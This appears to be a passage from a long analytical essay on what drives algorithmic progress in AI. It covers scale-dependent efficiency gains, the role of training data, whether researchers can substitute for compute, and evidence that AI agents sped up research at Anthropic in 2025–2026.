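| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalising signals before each layer | Normalising them after | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

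These gains are modest, and they don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro Transformer" with early versions of four components: the activation function, the position encoding, the normalisation and the learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern model would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T. Swapping single parts therefore exaggerates what each one contributed.

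The next comparison was with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Some improvements were too hard to test in small models, so their values came from published estimates. The largest were a factor of up to 3 for better data and about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Including these brought the total to about 76, still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

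### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing gain to scale. A *scale-independent* improvement saves the same proportion of compute in runs of any size. A *scale-dependent* improvement might save half the compute in a small run and 99% in a huge one.

To test whether the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on scale, researchers trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on ordinary web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a curve to the results. In both designs, the avoidable part of the error fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the transformer's avoidable error by 19%, while the LSTM needs about 24 times more for the same cut. So each time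 the transformer's training compute increases tenfold, its compute advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4.

In the experiments, the transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high level of error to 29 times at a lower one. Extending the fitted curves to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the smaller changes made since 2017 seem to improve efficiency by nearly the same factor at every scale.

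The other scale-dependent change is in how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to put most of it into a larger model and little into more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this *Chinchilla rebalancing* from the scaling laws, without training any models. By their formula it is worth a factor of 1.2 in a training run of 10^20 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 (their figure for a notable model of 2023) and about 18 at 10^24.

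Extrapolated to 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers that followed Kaplan's advice gives a 352-fold gain. Rebalancing multiplies this by 3.7, and all the scale-independent changes together multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The 3,360-fold gain is a factor of 6.5 below the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data, many small innovations or an error in the exponents might explain the difference.

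The total gain is very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics cards, and the LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 operations, so the projection covers five untested orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the error at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder way of making the same change gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so their large share is better established than the total.

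The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the calculation may understate the role of scale, because it treats the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which that gain keeps growing with compute. It is 7-fold for a run of 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold for a run of 10^20 in the other.

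### When better algorithms need bigger computers

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues explains with a toy model why this matters. Analysts usually assume that capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

C = A · T

They then measure A by dividing C by T. As an extreme alternative, suppose instead that

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms now raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to make use of them. Suppose researchers already have algorithms of quality 100, and the largest run has 10 units of compute.

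| Case | A | T | Capability C | Measured efficiency C/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Ten times the compute, no new ideas | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Ten times better algorithms, same compute | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A hundred times the compute, no new ideas | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |

In the second row, measured efficiency rises tenfold without any new discovery. In the third, researchers have improved the algorithms, but capability hasn't changed. In the last row, there is enough compute to get the full benefit of the known algorithms, so measured efficiency stays at 100 until researchers find new ones.

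Real algorithms are less extreme, but the transformer's history resembles the second row. After the transformer was invented in 2017, its measured advantage over the LSTM kept growing as labs ran it on more compute. Part of the apparent gain from research therefore depended on larger computers. An analyst who compares measured efficiency with the number of researchers will credit people hired after 2017 with some of this growth, and so overstate the return to research.

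The measured growth rate also depends on which architecture the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Compared with LSTMs, its models become about 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary transformers, its models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. At a fixed scale of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress brought a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring.

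The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, which is evidence that progress at a fixed level of performance can be faster than in the Gundlach experiments. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because GPT-2 is much larger than any model in those experiments, and its original training recipe may have been far from the best possible in 2019.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why the big discoveries depended on scale. Labs were expanding their training runs, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well in large runs and little reason to look for algorithms they lacked the compute to test. If compute had stopped growing, they might have searched for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic labs do to some extent today. On this account, the history doesn't show that researchers would have been stuck without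 more compute, because no leading lab ever had to work without it.

The main open question about the result is whether progress needed more compute or researchers simply worked on algorithms that suited the compute they had. If progress needed more compute, as in the toy model, a field with many researchers and a fixed amount of compute soon stalls. If researchers were only adapting to the compute available, the same effort could have produced different but comparable progress even if compute had not grown. Gundlach's experiments can't distinguish the two because they test only the algorithms that researchers found.

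Larger computers may also have made research easier. As Forethought points out, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, so almost anyone who tried one would notice. In small runs, careful tuning of an older method can hide the advantage of a new one.

### Better data

Neither way of measuring progress in language models fully separates better algorithms from better training text. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their threefold figure includes both. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of the progress, especially since about 2022. The main example compares two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 2, which have practically identical architectures and training set-ups. Qwen3 performs much better, which Millidge attributes to a larger data set with many synthetic examples of mathematics, code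 and test questions, aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure.

Millidge bases this judgment on experience and admits to having no detailed evidence. To test it, Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on both old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of that experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a model recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them in runs of up to 10^19 operations. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

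At the largest budget, six years of better data were equivalent to 12 times as much compute, and six years of better recipes to 3.7 times as much. The newest data and newest recipe together gave a gain of about 15-fold over the period, or 1.57 times a year. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is 44. The yearly figure is also well below threefold. Patel and Han think that is partly because their runs were too small to show the gains from scale-dependent methods.

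The advantage of data over recipes may shrink or reverse in larger runs. Much of the gain came from better filtering of web text, and filtering seems to matter less as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that on one collection of web text, the best policy shifted from keeping the top 3% to the top 10%. On another, the predicted best share for a run of 10^23 operations was 30%. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, conclude that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han think the main value of better recipes is that they stop very large runs from breaking down, which a comparison of small runs can't measure.

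These results cover only the filtering of existing text, not the synthetic and expert-written data that Millidge thinks matters most. Labs now pay doctors, scientists and other professionals to write questions and worked answers, and Millidge put the yearly revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. That work is research effort in a broad sense, but counts of researchers and chips leave it out, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what labs spend on it. If the data is aimed at the benchmarks, it will also raise scores more than general ability, and progress towards AGI would be slower than the efficiency figures suggest.

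### Counting the whole training process

All the estimates so far cover pretraining but leave out most of what labs do afterwards, including reinforcement learning. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter article by Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives a best guess that, for the whole training process, the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

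Ho stresses that this is a personal judgment that could change from day to day. It draws on several published estimates, mostly for pretraining, with central values from 3 to 20 times a year, and on a separate estimate that early reasoning models brought a single gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. The data is limited. In one case, two models with similar scores came out about a month apart, and the later one used a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this means efficiency grew by a factor of 5^12 a year.

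A tenfold gain in efficiency every year seems hard to reconcile with how little some designs have changed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, came nearly six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that the differences in design can explain a gain that large, and thinks that better data and scale-dependent methods both play a large part. Even with these, Ho isn't sure that the whole gain can be explained.

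Some of the measured gain comes from *distillation*, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and used 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, although training it requires the large one. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up with an existing model, but not the compute needed to train the first model at a new level of capability.

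Ho also points out that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. Testing this, or the tenfold figure, would require knowing how much compute labs use after pretraining, and they have published too little to show a trend.

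## Whether more researchers can make up for scarce computing power

The number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together throughout the boom, so the record doesn't show directly what either would have achieved alone. A lab with few chips and many clever researchers might have found much the same algorithms. Or every promising idea might need a large test, in which case extra researchers would mostly have waited for machines. Any forecast in which one input outgrows the other depends on which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

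### Substitutes and complements

The Jones equation treats research effort R as a single quantity. To build it from experimental compute K and labour L, economists often use a production function with a constant *elasticity of substitution*:

R = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, so a lab short of chips can hire more people to design experiments more carefully and discard weak ideas before testing them. If σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and extra people soon run out of useful work without extra chips. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that Douglas and Verstyuk used.

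Suppose compute has a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of the cost of developing a frontier model. A lab starts with one unit of each input, then multiplies its researchers by ten and buys no more chips. With a high σ of 2.58, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.61, and 10 to that power is 4.1. The weighted sum is 2/3 + 4.1/3, or about 2.03, which raised to the power 1.63 gives 3.2 units of effort. With σ at 0.1, the exponent is −9, so the labour term is practically zero and effort rises only to 1.05.

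| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 20 | no limit |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The entries are multiples of the original effort, and the pace of progress changes by less than they show whenever λ is below 1. At a λ of 0.4, close to the estimate for computer chess, ten times as many researchers would make progress 1.6 times as fast in the first row and 2% faster in the last.

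The ceiling in the third row depends heavily on how much weight compute gets. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the same value of σ and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The formula gives 32 if both inputs have equal weight and 7.6 if compute has a weight of two thirds. Nobody has observed a lab with anything close to unlimited researchers, so the choice between these weights is mostly a guess.

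If K means raw computing power, a value of σ near zero seems implausible. Compute per researcher has risen enormously since 2012. If researchers and computing power were nearly perfect complements, the number of researchers would long ago have become the only constraint, and labs would have had no reason to keep buying chips so much faster than they hired. The argument is weaker if research needs experiments close in size to the largest models, because those experiments have also become more expensive.

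### Two opposite answers from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from what labs chose to buy. A lab that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher when pay rises relative to the price of compute, and how much more depends on σ:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is pay and r is the price of computing. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a σ of 1 means that the lab doubles its compute per researcher. A σ of 2.58 means a sixfold increase, and a σ of zero means no change.

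Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each lab was probably using that year. Because no lab publishes its experimental compute, they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year.

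The first version of the regression gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, compute per researcher rose more than in proportion, as expected when the two are good substitutes.

The second version counts experiments instead of operations. It assumes that a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the current frontier model, so experiments become more expensive as frontier models grow. The cost of training a frontier model has risen far faster than anyone's pay. Under this assumption, experiments became more expensive relative to people, yet labs did not shift their spending towards people. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero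 would make people and experiments perfect complements.

The second result is weaker than it looks. If research compute is always a third of training compute, a lab can always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, so the data can't show how labs respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so it is nearly automatic that the regression explains almost all of the variation (98%).

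Whitfill and Wu tested the first result by making several changes to the sample and the data. In most of these tests σ stayed well above 1, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is slightly below 1, which would make researchers and compute complements.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive because it's unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites the estimates as a reason to think experimental compute could hold back AI progress, but leaves that possibility out of its own model.

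Without a reliable estimate of σ, researchers usually compromise by setting it at 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025) do this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using figures for OpenAI since late 2022, when compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold. They give compute a weight of two thirds, so effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, which makes the return to research slightly below 1. If compute stopped growing and staff kept its pace, effort would grow only 1.3-fold a year, and efficiency would eventually grow at about the same rate. More researchers would therefore keep progress going at about a quarter of its former pace on a logarithmic scale.

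### Where the compute goes

Most of the computing power that labs use for research and development doesn't train the models they release. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, not counting the cost of answering users' requests. It also estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $500 million in total on the final training runs for the models it released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that, since the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the size, length and hourly price of its run gives about $400 million.

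The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
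| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's figure is uncertain because a single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's final-run total, and estimates of that model's cost range from $5 million to $51 million. The shares also measure spending, and the share of operations that goes to final runs is probably higher, because chips often sit idle while researchers debug code or wait between experiments.

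The rest of the money, nine tenths of what labs spend on research compute, pays for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, failed runs and models that are never released. A large share at one moment is compatible with any value of σ, so it doesn't show that people can't replace compute. Estimating σ requires data on how the split between people and compute changes as their prices change, and nobody outside the labs has such data over time.

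These figures also undermine the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used, which put compute outside final runs at a third of final-run compute. Measured in spending, OpenAI's was about nine times its final-run compute. A constant error in the ratio would drop out of the regression, but a changing ratio would distort the results, and the ratio probably did change. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final run for its new flagship shrank. An analyst who measured OpenAI's research effort by its largest training runs would have seen a fall that year.

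### Many researchers with few chips

Universities and companies offer one possible comparison. Stanford HAI reports that in 2024 universities produced 68% of the AI publications whose authors' institutions are known, and companies produced 11.5%. But companies now build nearly all the notable models. Since 2014 Google has released 191, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the universities with the most, have released 26 each.

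This shows that people can't replace the compute in the final training run, as expected, because a model's capability depends directly on how much compute went into training it. But a count of models can't show whether people can replace the compute used for experiments in the search for better algorithms. Epoch AI's list is also biased towards large models, since one of its criteria for including a model is that it advanced the state of the art.

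Counting ideas would be a fairer test, but companies don't say which academic ideas went into their models, and they publish few of their own. Ho and Whitfill point out that large language models commonly use "residual connections", which came from computer vision, and that academic research often inspires OpenAI's work. They think compute and the number of researchers probably grew more slowly in universities than in the labs. If so, an estimate based on the labs alone overstates the growth of effort and understates the return to research.

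Researchers' choice of projects can also hide how much a lack of compute limits them. More than 500 AI researchers answered the survey in *Resource Democratization*, and they worried more about talent and data than about access to compute. Academics and people in industry mostly gave similar answers. One explanation, which the survey team gives in an article for AIhub, is that academics without much compute have already moved into subfields and projects that don't need it. Their work may go well, but it isn't the work they would have done with more chips, and it may contribute less to frontier models. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that matter most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check.

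Companies with different amounts of compute make a better comparison, because they are trying to build the same thing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It concludes that talent probably can't close a tenfold gap. DeepSeek, with far less compute than OpenAI, did develop influential methods for saving compute. But transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

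The labs with the most chips can also hire the researchers they want, because they pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. An advantage that seems to come from compute may therefore come partly from talent.

Copying also makes the comparison less clear. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less training compute. Distillation can reduce the compute needed a few-fold more. Copying lets a lab with few chips stay fairly close to the frontier, so its results overstate what its researchers could have discovered on their own with the same chips. But if copying replaced most experiments,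 followers would spend a much larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax does to some extent, and Z.ai doesn't.

### Experiments that could measure it

Because labs choose their own staff and compute, the cleanest way to estimate σ is by experiment. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms they find. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. If they do, many small experiments can replace a very large one, and scarce compute is less of an obstacle.

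How much the teams differ in size would matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues suggested a survey of research managers that would ask only about doublings. In the example above, doubling the researchers raises effort by 5% if σ is 0.1, by 26% if σ is 1 and by 30% if σ is 2.58. The survey might detect near-perfect complements, but no manager could tell a gain of 26% from one of 30%. Ten times the researchers would multiply effort by 2.2 if σ is 1 and by 3.2 if σ is 2.58. An experiment might separate those gains if it had a decent measure of research output, but hardly any lab would give one team ten times the staff of another just to measure the effect.

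AI agents make that kind of experiment practical, since a lab can add a hundred of them for a week and then switch them off. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. The results would show at what point additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work. But Trammell notes that copies of one model share the same biases, so a hundred of them may cover less ground than a much smaller group of people who disagree.

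*An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D* gives another reason to doubt such tests. Today's AI agents can't do a researcher's whole job, so adding more of them will show diminishing returns that might disappear once they can. This is a serious objection to using the results to predict the effects of full automation, but it matters less for explaining the boom, because people did nearly all the research then.

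Testing whether an algorithm helps in a frontier training run takes enough compute for such a run, so only a handful of companies can do it.

Labs could settle much of the question without experiments by publishing records they already hold. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how they divide compute between activities and what share of research spending goes on compute instead of people. They consider both fairly easy to calculate, and suggest that governments collect the figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Several years of such figures from each lab would replace the assumed one-third ratio, the weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's data. The figures would not remove the other difficulty, that labs buy more of everything when research is going well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also propose randomised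 comparisons of human, AI and mixed teams on research tasks, but skilled participants are expensive and the outcome depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

### Delays that more people and chips do not remove

Some research steps, most visibly the final training run, take time however many people a lab employs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 of the newer H100s, each about three times as powerful. The GPT-4.5 run had between five and twelve times the computing power but was probably no shorter.

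More chips could have shortened GPT-4's training run. If the work divided perfectly, 100,000 H100s could repeat it in about eight days. But labs use new chips to train bigger models, so frontier runs still take months. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The delay is therefore partly the labs' choice, but it also suggests that they couldn't get chips fast enough.

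Scarce computing power still limits how quickly a lab can learn from its largest runs. If each run takes 95 days and the design of the next depends on the result, a lab can complete at most three in a row in a year, however many researchers it has. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that knew every detail of a rival's new model on release day would need about three months to train its own.

Small experiments are much quicker, and a lab can run thousands of them at once. But each one is a chain of calculations in which later steps can't start until earlier ones finish, which Trammell calls serial depth. More chips let a lab run more chains at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each chain. People also need time to read the results, agree on what to try next and combine the pieces.

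The Jones equation leaves all of this out and allows any pace of progress if research effort, R, is large enough. As Ho and Whitfill observe, infinitely many researchers would produce infinite progress in five minutes. Lowering λ, the exponent on R, doesn't help, because each doubling of effort still speeds progress up by the same percentage as the last. Trammell instead proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use in parallel at any moment. Effort beyond that adds nothing until better tools and organisation raise the ceiling.

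If AI research had been at such a ceiling throughout the boom, tripling its effort every year would have changed little, and progress would have depended on the passage of time or on how fast the ceiling rose. Trammell doubts this describes the past. He thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work, and expects the ceiling to matter mainly once AI systems can multiply the number of researchers very quickly.

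## The speed-up since 2024 and its disputed causes

The three views of research give different forecasts only when research effort departs from its usual growth, which may have happened since 2024. Until then, the labs' research effort consisted of people and experimental compute, and both grew at a fairly steady rate. Now AI agents write much of the labs' code and help run their experiments, so the effective workforce may be growing much faster than the number of employees. This should speed up progress if the fixed-rate or harder-ideas view is right, but make no difference if the calendar view is right.

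The pace of frontier progress on the ECI nearly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's own pace roughly doubled in late 2025. AI agents could do little useful research in 2024, so the first speed-up needs another explanation. The second may be the first time AI labour has sped up AI research enough for outsiders to detect it.

The period since 2024 is a sharper test than the years of steady growth before it, but the extra research effort comes from the AI models themselves rather than from an outside cause, such as the military need that drove wartime production. A lab whose models improve quickly therefore gains more AI labour, whether or not that labour speeds up further progress.

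### Reinforcement learning and the 2024 break

The usual explanation for the 2024 speed-up is that labs began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Labs had been spending far less compute on this than on pretraining, so at first they could multiply that compute at little extra cost.

Suppose a lab uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total from 100 units to 109. Another tenfold increase raises it to 199, which is well within a year's growth if training compute grows fivefold a year. A third raises it to 1,099, about 5.5 times the previous total and more than a year's growth. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute, and the extra progress from scaling it faster fades.

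The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute spending. The ECI had shown no slowdown by the summer of 2026, when the frontier was still close to its steeper trend line.

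If this explanation is right, the 2024 break is weak evidence about the effect of more researchers. The labs' staff and chips did not suddenly multiply that year. The same growth in effort produced more progress because a new kind of training offered easier gains than the old one. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson similarly counts the boost from reinforcement learning as evidence that research effort yields somewhat more progress than he had thought. The strict calendar view doesn't explain the break either, since it predicts a constant pace. The break is compatible with a looser version, in which big discoveries arrive at unpredictable dates regardless of spending.

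### How much research work AI does

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its staff contributed eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

METR's Thomas Kwa has calculated that writing eight times as much code would multiply a researcher's total output by about 2.8, the square root of eight. He uses the Cobb–Douglas formula and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half.

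Kwa finds a gain of between 2.75 and 2.9 for most plausible degrees of substitution between coding and other work. The two must be at least partly interchangeable for researchers to produce eight times as much code. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of thinking and discussion to be useful, and coding took half the day, even instant coding would at most double the amount of code they produce.

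The weak point is the assumption that the new code is worth as much as the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by the same factor, Kwa's gain falls to about two. Researchers may also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a tool that diagrams a project. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

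People's own estimates of AI's effect on their work vary more widely. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the median participant thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by a factor of three. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that AI had raised their output by a factor of four. By October, they were reporting a factor of about twelve in informal emoji polls on Slack. Such self-reports have been wrong before. Developers in the early-2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

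Random assignment avoids the problem. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, some using Claude Opus 4.6 and others Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares two AI models four months apart, so it excludes any speed-up Opus 4.6 already provided. The task also had a clear score, and AI does best on tasks of that kind.

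AI seems to have helped less with deciding what to try. Kwa notes that Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported that the acceleration was mainly in engineering work, not research judgment. That is one company's view of its own research. If it is right, AI in early 2026 mainly helped people test their ideas faster, which raises research effort without replacing the people who choose the ideas.

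### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main evidence that AI labour has changed the pace at a leading lab comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

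Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty varies give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit about equally well. The ratio drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. To explain the drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the later rise an artefact, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less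 than its rivals do.

The ratio also depends on models that the public has never used. METR dated each of these by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the recent internal models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks that without them, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Claude Mythos model, and then continued at its earlier pace.

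A one-time jump is plausible because Mythos seems to belong to a new and larger class of model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, raises the possibility that the model used unusually much training compute, so progress might later fall back towards its old pace. The newer internal models are evidence against such a slowdown, because they stayed on the steeper line. But a commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

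METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If that is even roughly right, a large rise in research labour raised the pace, and the strict calendar view is false. However, the 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

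Outsiders can compare the benchmark trend with public scores, but they can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it might therefore not settle the argument.

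The process also gives reasons for caution. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. However, the result did not simply match what people in the field expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

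### One doubling at each lab

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI labour was the reason. The industry's frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI did, overtaking the other labs and setting the records for a while. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. That change looks much like OpenAI's, with the slope suddenly doubling and the trend roughly straight before and after.

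Each of the two labs doubled its pace once. If coding agents had caused a second doubling on top of the one from reasoning models, the industry's frontier would now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. On this reading, the simplest explanation is that both labs' doublings came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

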